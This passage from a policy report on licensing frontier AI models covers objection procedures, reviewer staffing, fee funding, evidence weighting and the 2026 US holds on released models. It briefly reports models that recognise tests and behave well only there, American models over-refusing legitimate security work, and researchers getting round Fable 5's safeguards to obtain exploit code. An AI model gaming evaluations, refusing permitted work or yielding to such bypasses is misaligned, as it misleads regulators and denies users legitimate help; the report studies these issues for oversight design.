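Some intervenors oppose the technology itself and no evidence will satisfy them, which is the last complaint against funding them. In 1971, for example, nuclear critics were calling for all 11 operating plants to shut down. But scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the Union of Concerned Scientists' technical concerns, though they did not endorse its alarming language. An authority can judge whether a calculation is wrong without asking why someone checked it. Supporters of the technology can claim funding too, and Californians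 for Green Nuclear Power has a claim for $52,273 in the same queue as the environmental groups.

### What AI law offers challengers

No AI law in force appears to provide funding for outside parties to contest a model's release. American developers do not need federal approval, so there is no application to oppose. The EU AI Act lets companies that build on a general-purpose model complain about its provider, but does not fund them to investigate.

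The main American bills focus on government testing and hired verifiers rather than on funding challengers, but two proposals could provide parts of an objection procedure. Senator Warner's bill would create a public registry of frontier models (PolicyRisk, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, 2026), where outsiders could learn that a model was coming. A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, September 2026), which would give outsiders a decision to contest.

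For now, American challengers mostly have to sue. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026). The nonprofits want to stop the companies from developing systems that they say spread biological weapons and cyberattacks. A lawsuit can take years, so it is a poor way to question a single test of a model before its release.

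### A sketch of an objection procedure for AI

The following procedure is an illustrative design, not an existing proposal. It assumes that a law requires approval and that the authority has 30 to 45 days to decide.

1. **Preparation.** Canada's regulator can take 25 business days, or five weeks, after applications close to tell groups whether they will get money. An AI review might be over by then. The authority therefore has to approve a pool of perhaps 20 groups in advance, check their staff and settle the confidentiality terms. Developers and their rivals can't join.
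2. **Notice.** On the first day the authority publishes the model's name, its intended uses and the developer's main safety claims. Groups in the pool also receive the index of test runs.
3. **Objections.** Each group can file up to three objections of two pages each. An objection must name the claim, explain what may be wrong with the evidence, and identify a record or test that could settle the matter. "AI is too dangerous" would fail, but "the hacking test used a broken tool" would pass.
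4. **Grants.** The authority admits up to four groups and gives each a fixed $150,000, half at once and half on delivery of a report, whatever the report concludes. This would pay five specialists $1,500 a day for 20 working days. Computing time comes from a separate allowance.
5. **Supervised access.** The groups read the relevant transcripts in a secure room, with a log of what they open. They can take notes but not copies. Authority staff run any new tests that the groups design.
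6. **Questions and ruling.** The groups question the engineers who ran the developer's tests. The authority then upholds, rejects or leaves open each objection, and publishes its reasons with any dangerous details removed.

Suppose a developer reports that its model failed all 8,000 attempts at a hacking task. A university team notices in the index that one of the model's tools crashed often, and asks for 2,000 new attempts with a working tool. If the model succeeds in 40 of them, the developer's claim is wrong. If it never succeeds, the true success rate under those conditions is probably below 0.15%. In that case the objection has failed, but the authority has better evidence, so the team should get its second payment either way.

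The cost of computing depends heavily on the task. At $3 per chip-hour, the 2,000 attempts would cost $300 if each took three chip-minutes, and $384,000 if each used eight chips for eight hours. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports a similar amount for METR's inquiry into a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The inquiry used $400,000 worth of tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for). OpenAI paid for the tokens. A challenger should not have to ask the developer to pay for computing, so the authority should control the allowance. With four grants and $400,000 of computing, the procedure would cost $1 million per application, or 0.05% of the value of the $2 billion release in the earlier examples.

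| Step | 45-day review | 30-day review |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| Objections due | Day 8 | Day 5 |
| Authority admits objections and pays first half of grants | Day 10 | Day 7 |
| Groups study files and request tests | Days 11–27 | Days 8–18 |
| Developer replies | Days 28–32 | Days 19–21 |
| Questioning | Days 33–34 | Day 22 |
| Ruling on each objection | Day 40 | Day 27 |
| Decision on release | Day 45 | Day 30 |

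The groups would have 17 days for their main work in the longer review and 11 in the shorter one. That is enough time to regrade transcripts, look for missing runs or repeat a test with a better prompt, but not to design a new test for a danger the developer never considered, since even professional testers with three weeks often find only obvious weaknesses. The authority could pause the review period once, for up to 15 days, if an admitted objection concerns a missing test that might change its decision.

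A court appeal won't fit into either schedule. The law could let a group appeal after release, on the ground that the authority ignored or misread its objection, and let a judge suspend the approval in urgent cases. Suspension would do little once a model's weights were public, so the authority should publish its rulings on open-weight models at least a week before release.

Strict screening of objections could defeat the procedure. In a licensing case before the core cooling hearings, opponents raised 31 safety objections, according to an appeals court opinion on Justia. The licensing board rejected 17, the opponents dropped three, and the board accepted one for a hearing. It held back the other ten because they challenged the AEC's rules rather than the plant. An AI authority will receive similar objections, such as that its pass mark is too low for every model. It should not settle those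 within 30 days, but it should have to answer them when it next revises its standards.

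## Staffing the review and paying for it with fees

A few administrators can check that a submission contains every required document, but contesting the submission takes people who could have done the developer's work themselves. They must be able to notice, for example, that a model failed a hacking test because its tools kept crashing, then write a better version of the test, run it, and defend the result to the engineers who built the original.

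### Who has to be on the team

Britain's AI Security Institute already hires people for this kind of work. Its job advert *Misuse Red Team*, with a deadline in September 2026, describes a team that attacks the safeguards of frontier models. Research scientists choose the questions and design the experiments, and research engineers build the systems that run them. The institute wants applicants with hands-on research experience with large language models and a record of publishing at leading conferences, and developers want to hire the same people.

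Knowing how language models work is only part of the job. A team of ten for one submission might look like this:

| Staff | Number | What they would contest |
|---|---|---|
| Research engineers | 4 | Whether better prompts, tools or training would raise the score |
| Specialists in biology, chemistry or hacking | 2 | Whether an answer marked as a failure would still help an attacker |
| Statistician | 1 | Whether the number of attempts supports the claim |
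| Interpretability researcher (who studies a model's internal signals) | 1 | Whether the model behaved well because it recognised the test |
| Data and security auditor | 1 | Whether the logs account for every run |
| Lead reviewer | 1 | Whether the safety case holds together |

### Staff, money and pay

The American testing centre CAISI recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Washington think tank IFP also counts part of a government loan, which brings its figure closer to $15 million. IFP estimates that a specialist earning $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, costs about $350,000 a year with overheads. At that rate, the whole $10 million would pay for about 28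 specialists.

IFP estimates that the centre needs $26 million a year for a minimal programme and at least $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. A House bill would provide $20 million, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. None of these budgets is for approving models. Even the $84 million includes only about $5.7 million for computing, which would pay for about 15 hacking tests of 2,000 long attempts each, at the $384,000 per test calculated earlier.

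Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger, with about 200 staff. It says more than 100 of them are technical. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

Counts of the European staff differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. The Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together employ 71 people, and that the Commission expects about 40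 more posts in 2027, which would bring the total to about 111. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Older safety regulators are even bigger. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute reported that Britain's nuclear regulator had around 700 staff and its aviation regulator more than 1,000, and argued that an AI regulator should have comparable funding.

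| | United States (CAISSI) | United Kingdom (AI Security Institute) | European Union (AI Office) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $10 million would pay for about 28 specialists | About 200, more than 100 of them technical | More than 140, about 40 of them in the safety unit |
| Yearly budget | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | About $80 million, before the new £120 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
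| Technical pay | Up to $195,200 on the ordinary scale | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 | Roughly €50,000 to €100,000 for contract specialists, before allowances |

Anthropic's adverts for research engineers in 2025 typically offered salaries from about $300,000 to more than $500,000, plus shares. The British maximum was worth about $190,000 at that year's exchange rates. The British institute has still recruited former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It offers access to unreleased models and direct influence on government, which few other employers can match. It is harder to know whether people will stay after a few years.

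The AI Office has found recruitment harder. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the posts of safety unit head and lead scientific adviser were vacant when the office had more than 125 staff. Its early recruits included one person from Google and another from the British institute, so public bodies are competing for staff with each other as well as with developers.

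### Four ways to find reviewers

**Special pay scales** create the fewest conflicts of interest. The AI Security Institute adds a "technical talent allowance" to ordinary civil service pay. At the top of its range, a £145,000 salary is £74,605 in base pay and £70,395 in allowance. In the US, a 2016 law lets the FDA pay some scientists as much as the president's $400,000 salary, and IFP notes that CAISI's parent institute can already pay senior technical staff above the normal ceiling. An AI authority should have this power from the start, because it can't build a review team by making exceptions one at a time.

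**Secondments and short contracts** bring in people who would never join the civil service permanently. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that the American centre needs people to come for "tours of duty", FedScoop reports. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest research alongside ordinary federal employment. But a reviewer who expects to work for a developer next year has a reason not to upset it. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) calls the movement of staff between the FDA and industry an endemic problem.

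A regulator can require staff seconded from developers to sell their shares, stay away from their former employer's models, and wait before joining another developer. Barring them from rivals' models too would leave them almost nothing to review, because the few leading developers nearly all compete with one another. A workable compromise is to let them design tests for a rival's model, while permanent staff grade the answers and sign the findings. Secondees from universities and government laboratories need fewer restrictions.

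**Contractors** can supply skills that an authority needs only occasionally, but their other clients can create conflicts of interest. In October 2026, the company Scale worked in partnership with CAISSI to publish DualChem, a set of questions to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Someone without a stake in any developer should check the questions before an authority relies on them, although Meta's stake is not evidence that they are biased. American nuclear law requires the NRC's contractors to disclose outside interests that might bias their work, and an AI law could do the same.

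Free computing creates a similar dependence. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will study biological threats and won't approve models. An authority that does approve models would struggle to refuse a donor's next release after accepting such a gift, or at least to convince anyone that the gift hadn't influenced its decision. The authority should pay for its own computing, including any AI models it uses to read transcripts and write tests. Those models can save a lot of staff time, but the best ones come from the companies under review, so the authority should use models from at least two developers and have people check a sample of the work.

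**Sharing reviewers** lets several authorities use the same scarce experts. The European Medicines Agency, for example, relies on experts from national agencies, and its committee appoints a lead reviewer and a second reviewer, usually from different countries, for each application. IFP expects the US Energy and Homeland Security departments to help develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Sharing saves money, but one team's mistake can mislead every authority that relies on its work. It is worth paying two teams to review the most important claims independently.

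### The 1992 bargain over drug reviews

All these arrangements cost money, and in American drug regulation much of it comes from the companies under review. By the early 1990s the FDA was taking more than two years to review a typical new drug. Companies wanted faster decisions, and Congress did not want to pay for more reviewers. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for meeting deadlines. The agency aimed to act within 12 months on 90% of standard applications, and within six months on 90% of applications for drugs that promised a major advance. It later cut the standard target to ten months.

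The agency has promised only to answer by the deadline, which it can do by approving the application, refusing it, or sending a letter that lists what is wrong with it.

To keep company money from replacing public money, the law lets the FDA collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own funding above a minimum, adjusted for inflation. Even so, fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs. In fiscal 2026 a company paid about $4.7 million to file an application with clinical data, but since 2017 applications have supplied only about 20% of the fee income. The rest comes from annual charges on approved drugs, a much more predictable source.

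Congress has to renew the fee scheme every five years, and the industry helps write each renewal. FDA officials negotiate with drug industry trade associations over what the fees will pay for and which deadlines the agency will meet. Since 2007 the agency has also had to consult patient and consumer groups and publish minutes of the industry negotiations, but those groups do not take part in the negotiations themselves. The agency then sends the agreement to Congress, which has little time to change it. In 2022 the renewal became law on 30 September, the day the old authority expired. Without the renewal, the FDA would have had to prepare for layoffs. The current authority expires on 30 September 2027, and the agency is due to send Congress its recommendations by 15 January that year.

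The AI Now Institute accepts that the fees give the FDA enough money for reviews, but objects that the agency must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay the fees. It thinks this weakens the FDA and gives the industry leverage. Early limits on how the FDA could spend the fees support that concern. Until 2002, the FDA could spend them on reviewing new drugs but not on monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale. Companies got the faster reviews they were paying for, while safety monitoring depended on money from Congress. From the start, an AI fee should cover testing after release, because developers keep changing their models.

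### Whether the deadlines made drugs less safe

Congress's audit office found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated the value of the faster reviews. They put the gain at $7 billion to $11 billion for companies and $7 billion to $20 billion for consumers, or $14 billion to $31 billion in total. They converted the total to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They compared this with an "extreme upper bound" of about 56,000 life-years lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. On those figures, the reform's benefits were much larger than its harms.

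Philipson and colleagues, however, calculated the life-years by dividing the economic gains, including the companies' profits, by $100,000 per life-year, not by counting patients who lived longer. If only consumers' gains count, the range falls to between 70,000 and 200,000 life-years, and the lower end is not far above the upper bound on the harm. That bound also leaves out injuries from drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings.

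Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn looked for the harm more directly in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) and found that FDA approvals clustered shortly before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. These estimates are imprecise because few drugs are withdrawn, and the 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

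FDA officials said that the study contained errors and that the association was not statistically significant when they used the agency's own records. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected the errors and published revised estimates, but maintained their conclusion. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues published another analysis, which again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

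The association is plausible but not firmly established. Difficult applications tend to take longer, so drugs approved near the deadline may already have been riskier. Philipson's and Carpenter's results could also both be true, because a deadline might help patients on average while causing a few doubtful drugs to be approved.

Reviews may have become faster because of the extra staff rather than the fees themselves. In 2003 Carpenter and colleagues compared the FDA's approval times with its staffing and found that the number of reviewers mattered, but found little sign that the source of their pay did. If that is right, a government could get most of the speed by hiring enough reviewers, without giving companies a say over the deadlines.

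The authority should have to answer an AI developer by the deadline, as it does for drugs, and a list of unresolved questions should count as an answer. It should also publish how many models it approves in the final week before each deadline and how often those models later cause trouble. It would then notice a pattern like the one Carpenter found within a few years, instead of waiting for outside researchers to find it.

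### Nuclear fees without a negotiated deal

The NRC depends on company money even more than the FDA does. Congress requires it to recover nearly all of its budget through fees, except for certain activities. It bills applicants for work on their applications, at $318 an hour in fiscal 2025, and charges each operating reactor more than $5 million a year. The annual fees bring in most of the money.

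Congress sets the NRC's budget, and the agency calculates the charges needed to recover it and publishes them as a draft rule. Companies can comment on the draft, but the NRC doesn't need their agreement, and it doesn't negotiate a package of fees and performance targets with the industry every five years. Collecting more in fees also doesn't give the agency more to spend. It therefore has less reason to please applicants, although companies can still lobby Congress.

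Annual fees have a weakness too, because they can rise when fewer companies are left to pay them. As reactors closed during the 2010s, the remaining plants had to cover more of the regulator's fixed costs, and their owners complained. In 2019 Congress capped the annual charge per reactor. An AI levy would face similar complaints if one of the few developers paying it failed or merged with another.

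Hourly billing gives applicants a reason to file a complete and well-organised submission, because every unclear chapter costs them money. It also gives them a reason to complain about each question. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 reduced the hourly rate for companies applying to build advanced reactors, which fell to $148 in October 2025. The Act also requires the NRC to decide within 25 months on certain applications for new reactors at or next to existing nuclear sites, and makes it easier for the agency to hire exceptionally qualified people.

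Executive Order 14300, the 2025 order that also cut back the nuclear safety committee, went further. It directed the NRC to set deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for decisions on keeping existing ones running. To enforce the deadlines, it called for fixed caps on the hourly fees that the NRC can recover. Once a review reaches its cap, the agency has to find other money for any further hours. The deadlines can be paused only if the applicant is at fault.

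This is a bad way to enforce a deadline. Reviews usually run over because the design is new or the evidence is weak, and the cap makes those reviews the most expensive for the regulator. The NRC had already started to work faster without it. In May 2025, six days after the order, it approved a larger version of NuScale's reactor. That was less than two years after it accepted the application, whereas the technical review of the original design took more than three. The improvement is probably due in large part to reviewers already knowing the basic design, which suggests that experienced staff can save more time than a financial penalty.

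### A budget for twenty submissions

Suppose an AI authority receives 20 submissions a year, and each needs ten staff for six months. That is five staff-years per submission, or 100 in total. If a staff-year costs $400,000 with overheads, the reviews cost $40 million a year, or $2 million each. A fee covering that cost would be less than half of what a drug company pays, and 0.1% of the value of the $2 billion release in the earlier examples.

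The $400,000 per staff-year covers overheads as well as pay. At IFP's ratio of total cost to pay, it corresponds to a salary of about $223,000. If the authority paid salaries of $400,000 to compete with developers, and overheads rose in proportion, a staff-year would cost about $717,000 and each submission about $3.6 million. That is still under 0.2% of the value of the release, so the cost to developers is a poor reason to hire weaker reviewers.

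Time is the tighter constraint. A review that takes ten people six months requires 60 staff-months of work. Finishing it in the 45 days sketched in the last section would take 40 people, and finishing it in 30 days would take 60. If two developers filed in the same week, the authority would need 80 of its 100 reviewers to finish in 45 days, and 120 reviewers to finish in 30. The authority would do better to start during training, when a small team can learn the developer's tools and agree on the test plan. It would then need the full team only for the final version.

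If submissions fall from 20 to eight, application fees of $2 million each bring in $16 million, but the 100 reviewers still cost $40 million. The authority could dismiss 60 of them and hope to find others when submissions recover, or raise the fee to $5 million. It could also become reluctant to discourage anyone from applying, which would be the worst outcome for safety.

An annual levy removes most of this risk. If the authority copied the FDA's current mix, it would raise 80% of the $40 million through a levy and the rest through a fee of $400,000 per submission. With eight submissions, its income would be $35.2 million, leaving a gap of $4.8 million. A reserve equal to ten weeks' spending, about $7.7 million, would cover the gap for a year and a half.

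### An annual levy or general taxation

A levy based on AI spending would also reach developers that keep their most capable models internal and so never pay an application fee for them. Six developers at the FRONTIER Act's threshold for licensed verifiers would together spend about $20 billion a year, so a $40 million levy would be 0.2% of that spending.

General taxation seems more independent, because the authority doesn't rely on money from the companies it reviews. But it does depend on politicians, and CAISI's experience in 2026 was discouraging. Its new director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its research. Former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House, according to ABC News. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials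 to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there. Supporters of the change say it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the tech industry, so tax funding may not keep out the industry's influence either.

Britain shows that taxation can also pay for a strong institute when ministers want one. The difficulty is that the next government may not.

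| | Fee per application | Annual levy | General taxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income if submissions fall from 20 to eight | $16 million | $40 million | $40 million, if the legislature agrees |
| Who can put pressure on the authority through its budget? | Applicants | Developers, by lobbying over the rate | The government and legislature |
| Do developers pay for work on internal models? | No | Yes | No, taxpayers do |
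| Main risk | Too few reviewers, or too much eagerness for applications | A bill that a few companies share | Sudden cuts or political direction |

A levy seems the best main source of money if the law sets its formula and the levy has no expiry date. Developers then couldn't use a renewal every five years to bargain over deadlines, which the authority should set itself after public consultation. A smaller sum from taxation could pay for work that benefits everyone, such as developing new tests, and keep a core team employed if a legal challenge disrupted the levy.

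A levy still needs protection from the ordinary budget process. Drug fees count as part of the FDA's annual appropriation, so during the 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 the agency could not accept new applications that required a fee, though it could continue reviews with fees it had already collected. An AI law could avoid this by letting the authority spend the levy without a yearly vote, as American bank regulators do with the charges they collect. Congress would then have less control over the spending, so the law should also cap the levy and require a public audit of how the authority uses it.

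## Reaching and explaining a decision when evidence stays incomplete

Even a well-staffed regulator will reach its deadline with some questions unanswered. It still has to decide and justify the decision in public. To do either well, it needs to keep track of where each piece of evidence came from.

### How much a pass should count

Suppose that 10% of the models an authority reviews are unsafe, and that an honestly run test passes 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. Out of 10,000 models, 8,550 safe ones and 200 unsafe ones would pass. A pass therefore lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 10% to about 2.3% (200 out of 8,750).

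If the developer ran the test eight times and submitted only the best result, nearly all of the 9,000 safe models would have a pass to submit, but so would 832 of the 1,000 unsafe ones. A pass would then lower the chance that a model is unsafe only from 10% to about 8.5%. Often the authority won't know how many times the developer ran the test. If it thinks one run and eight runs are equally likely, the chance is about 5.6%, so an honest developer's pass counts for much less if it can't prove that it ran the test only once.

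A second test with the same error rates, run by the authority or an outside team, could catch most of the unsafe models that passed the first. If the two tests' errors are independent, only 166 of the 832 unsafe models would pass again, and the chance would fall to about 1.9%. But a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could pass both for the same reason.

| Chance that an unsafe model that passed the first round also passes the second | Chance that the model is unsafe after both passes |
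|---|---|
| 20% (unrelated mistakes) | 1.9% |
| 60% | 5.5% |
| 95% | 8.5% |
| 100% | 8.9% |

If an unsafe model has a 95% chance of passing the second test, the same as a safe model, then a pass is no evidence of safety. If its chance is 100%, a pass counts slightly against the model, because safe models sometimes fail. A second team that repeats the first team's method may therefore add very little. A different method, such as building the test from real customers' tasks, would be more useful.

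The results also depend heavily on the starting estimate.

| Starting chance that the model is unsafe | After one honest pass | After the best of eight | After the best of eight and an unrelated second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 8.5% | 1.9% |
| 30% | 8.3% | 26.3% | 7.0% |

These figures are correct only if the eight runs are independent and the authority knows the test's error rates. It mostly doesn't know them for frontier models. Researchers can estimate them by training models to misbehave and counting how many the test catches, but a model that became dangerous by accident may be harder to catch. The authority should work with a range of figures and check whether its decision changes within that range.

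For each piece of evidence, the authority should ask how likely it would have been to receive the same evidence if the model were unsafe. It would quite likely still have received a favourable result if the developer selected which results to submit, but it would usually have been much less likely to get one from a test it designed and ran itself. Unfavourable results need less discounting, because a developer has little reason to seek them out and submit them.

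### Approving, refusing or asking for more

Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would cause $50 billion of harm on average, and that refusing a safe one would cost society $2 billion in lost benefits. If those are the only two choices, the authority should approve when

chance that the model is unsafe < cost of a wrong refusal ÷ (cost of a wrong refusal + cost of a wrong approval).

Here the limit is 2 ÷ 52, or about 3.8%. A model with one honest pass is below it, and a model with the best of eight is above it.

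The authority can also ask for more evidence. Suppose an independent second test costs $100 million, mostly from a two-week delay, and the authority approves the model only if the model passes.

| Choice | Expected loss after one honest pass | Expected loss after the best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Approve now | $1.1 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Refuse | $2.0 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Order the second test, then decide | $0.4 billion | $1.0 billion |

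Ordering the test is the best choice in both columns, but only because its result could change the decision. If an unsafe model that passed the first round had a 60% chance of passing the second, a pass would leave the best-of-eight model at 5.5%, still above the limit. The authority would then refuse approval whatever the result, and the $100 million would be wasted. An authority that requests more evidence should state which result would lead to approval.

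Sometimes an applicant never supplies the missing evidence. In January 2022 the NRC refused an application by the company Oklo to build a small reactor in Idaho, because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and the plant's safety systems. The NRC had not found the reactor dangerous, but the burden of proof was on Oklo. The company could apply again.

The decision depends more on the dollar figures than on any test result. If the harm from an unsafe model averaged $1 trillion, the limit on the chance that the model is unsafe would fall to 0.2%. Even two unrelated honest passes would not be enough, because they leave a 0.5% chance. Estimates of catastrophic harm are largely guesses, so the authority should publish the ones it uses.

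### The argument that delay costs lives

Critics of approval requirements think officials badly underestimate the harm done by wrongly refusing approval. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that a safety evaluation must count the benefits lost while people wait. Besides beta blockers, the essay cites the AIDS crisis. In 1988, more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the FDA for access to experimental treatments. The essay also cites the early days of COVID-19, when FDA procedures delayed testing.

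The argument could be even stronger for AI, because a drug treats a few conditions while a general-purpose model can help with diagnosis, research and computer security. Suppose a new model would prevent 10,000 more deaths a year than the one it replaces. If a review delayed its release by 45 days, about 1,200 people would die whom the new model would have saved.

Delay may also add little safety if people can get similar abilities elsewhere. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the American testing framework leaves out open models, which include some of China's most advanced. In a letter published by Senator Mark Warner's office, five senators described a company that OpenAI's models had broken into during a test. The company had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because American models refused to do much of the work. Overcautious safeguards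 caused that problem, not a government review, but a long review could also push customers to foreign models.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The essay contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model stays current. Most of the drug's development time goes to laboratory work and trials, and the FDA's target for a standard review is ten months. People can also keep using the old model while a new one is reviewed, so the review delays only the improvement.

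The main reply is that review produces knowledge the market would not. After 1962 the FDA reviewed the drugs it had cleared for safety alone since 1938. By 1984 it had dealt with about 3,400 products and judged more than 1,000 of them ineffective, although doctors had been prescribing them for years. In March 2020 the FDA let companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests before it had reviewed them. Many turned out to be inaccurate, and in May the agency began requiring companies to submit their data.

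Review can also speed up adoption. A doctor can prescribe a new drug without rerunning its trials, and a hospital might buy an AI system sooner if someone competent had already checked it. This benefit is hard to measure and depends on people having good reason to trust the reviewer.

Delaying a model's release for review is justified in some cases and not in others. A delay of a few weeks can be justified if officials test something important and report what they find. If they hold the model back without testing it, or keep the findings to themselves, the public waits just as long and learns nothing.

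### The models held back in summer 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the public. Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national from both, including those living in the United States (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

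Anthropic itself gave the fullest public explanation, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

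Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. The company said researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

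The public explanation doesn't fully account for the government's actions. If Anthropic was right that much weaker models could do the same things, the 18-day ban prevented very little. If it was wrong, a filter against one technique seems a weak reason to lift the ban. Officials may have had other evidence that they didn't publish. Most of the weaker models are on sale, so outsiders could easily check Anthropic's claim, but they would need the Amazon report to repeat the test.

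OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the next model the government held back. On 26 June OpenAI released it to only about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release. It also said the model had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, and some building blocks for an attack, but had not produced a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI objected to making this process the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

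The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government doesn't appear to have published its reasons for the request or the clearance.

### Criticism from left and right

Executive Order 14409 prohibits using its voluntary review as a mandatory licensing system. Yet Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

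Writing for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argued in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that this approach might be worse than an FDA for AI. Cato also opposes an FDA for AI, but Londoño conceded that the FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under a process that companies can predict and Congress can oversee. In the Fable case, by contrast, the government relied on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert evaluation, and the company had to negotiate in private. Londoño concluded that companies would expect retaliation if they declined a "voluntary" test.

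The five senators, all Democrats, accepted that the government might have had real security concerns. In their letter of 4 August, they objected to restrictions that nobody could predict and requested answers within 30 days. They asked how officials tell an isolated way around the safeguards from a fixable weakness or an unacceptable capability. They also asked what law allows the government to demand changes to a model, how it records those demands, and how a company can submit evidence or appeal.

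The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that secret rules could allow favouritism. A president could give one political party's committee early access to a model and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's model while letting a rival's go ahead. The think tank presents both cases as hypothetical. Like Cato, it wants Congress to write the rules. The Senate draft described by Stan would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court.

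The testing framework that CBS News found unpublished in September is still secret. Only the participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it.

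The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get the US government's framework for reviewing AI models before release. The first records it received ran to 132 pages, nearly all blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). On 30 October the government withheld another 30 records in full, on grounds that included national security and commercial confidentiality. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the official list of those records. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, and another 28 identify the "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model.

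The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, and perhaps its exact pass marks too, since a developer could adjust a model to score just under them. But keeping all seven pages secret seems unnecessary, because a basic description of which models the framework covers, who decides and how to appeal would not help a hacker.

Keeping the standard for approval secret could also cause legal trouble. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before someone can speak, but nobody yet knows how far they would treat releasing a model as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a prompt decision, quick access to a court, and proof from the censor that a ban was justified. If judges applied these requirements to AI models, the government would have to justify each refusal, and it would find that very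 hard to do with a secret standard.

### What drug and nuclear regulators publish

The FDA and the NRC also handle trade secrets, and the NRC handles information that could help a saboteur, but both publish long explanations of their decisions. A 2007 law requires the FDA to publish its main review documents within 30 days of first approving a drug with a new active ingredient. These documents must include a summary of the critical issues, any disagreements with the company or among the reviewers, and how the agency resolved them.

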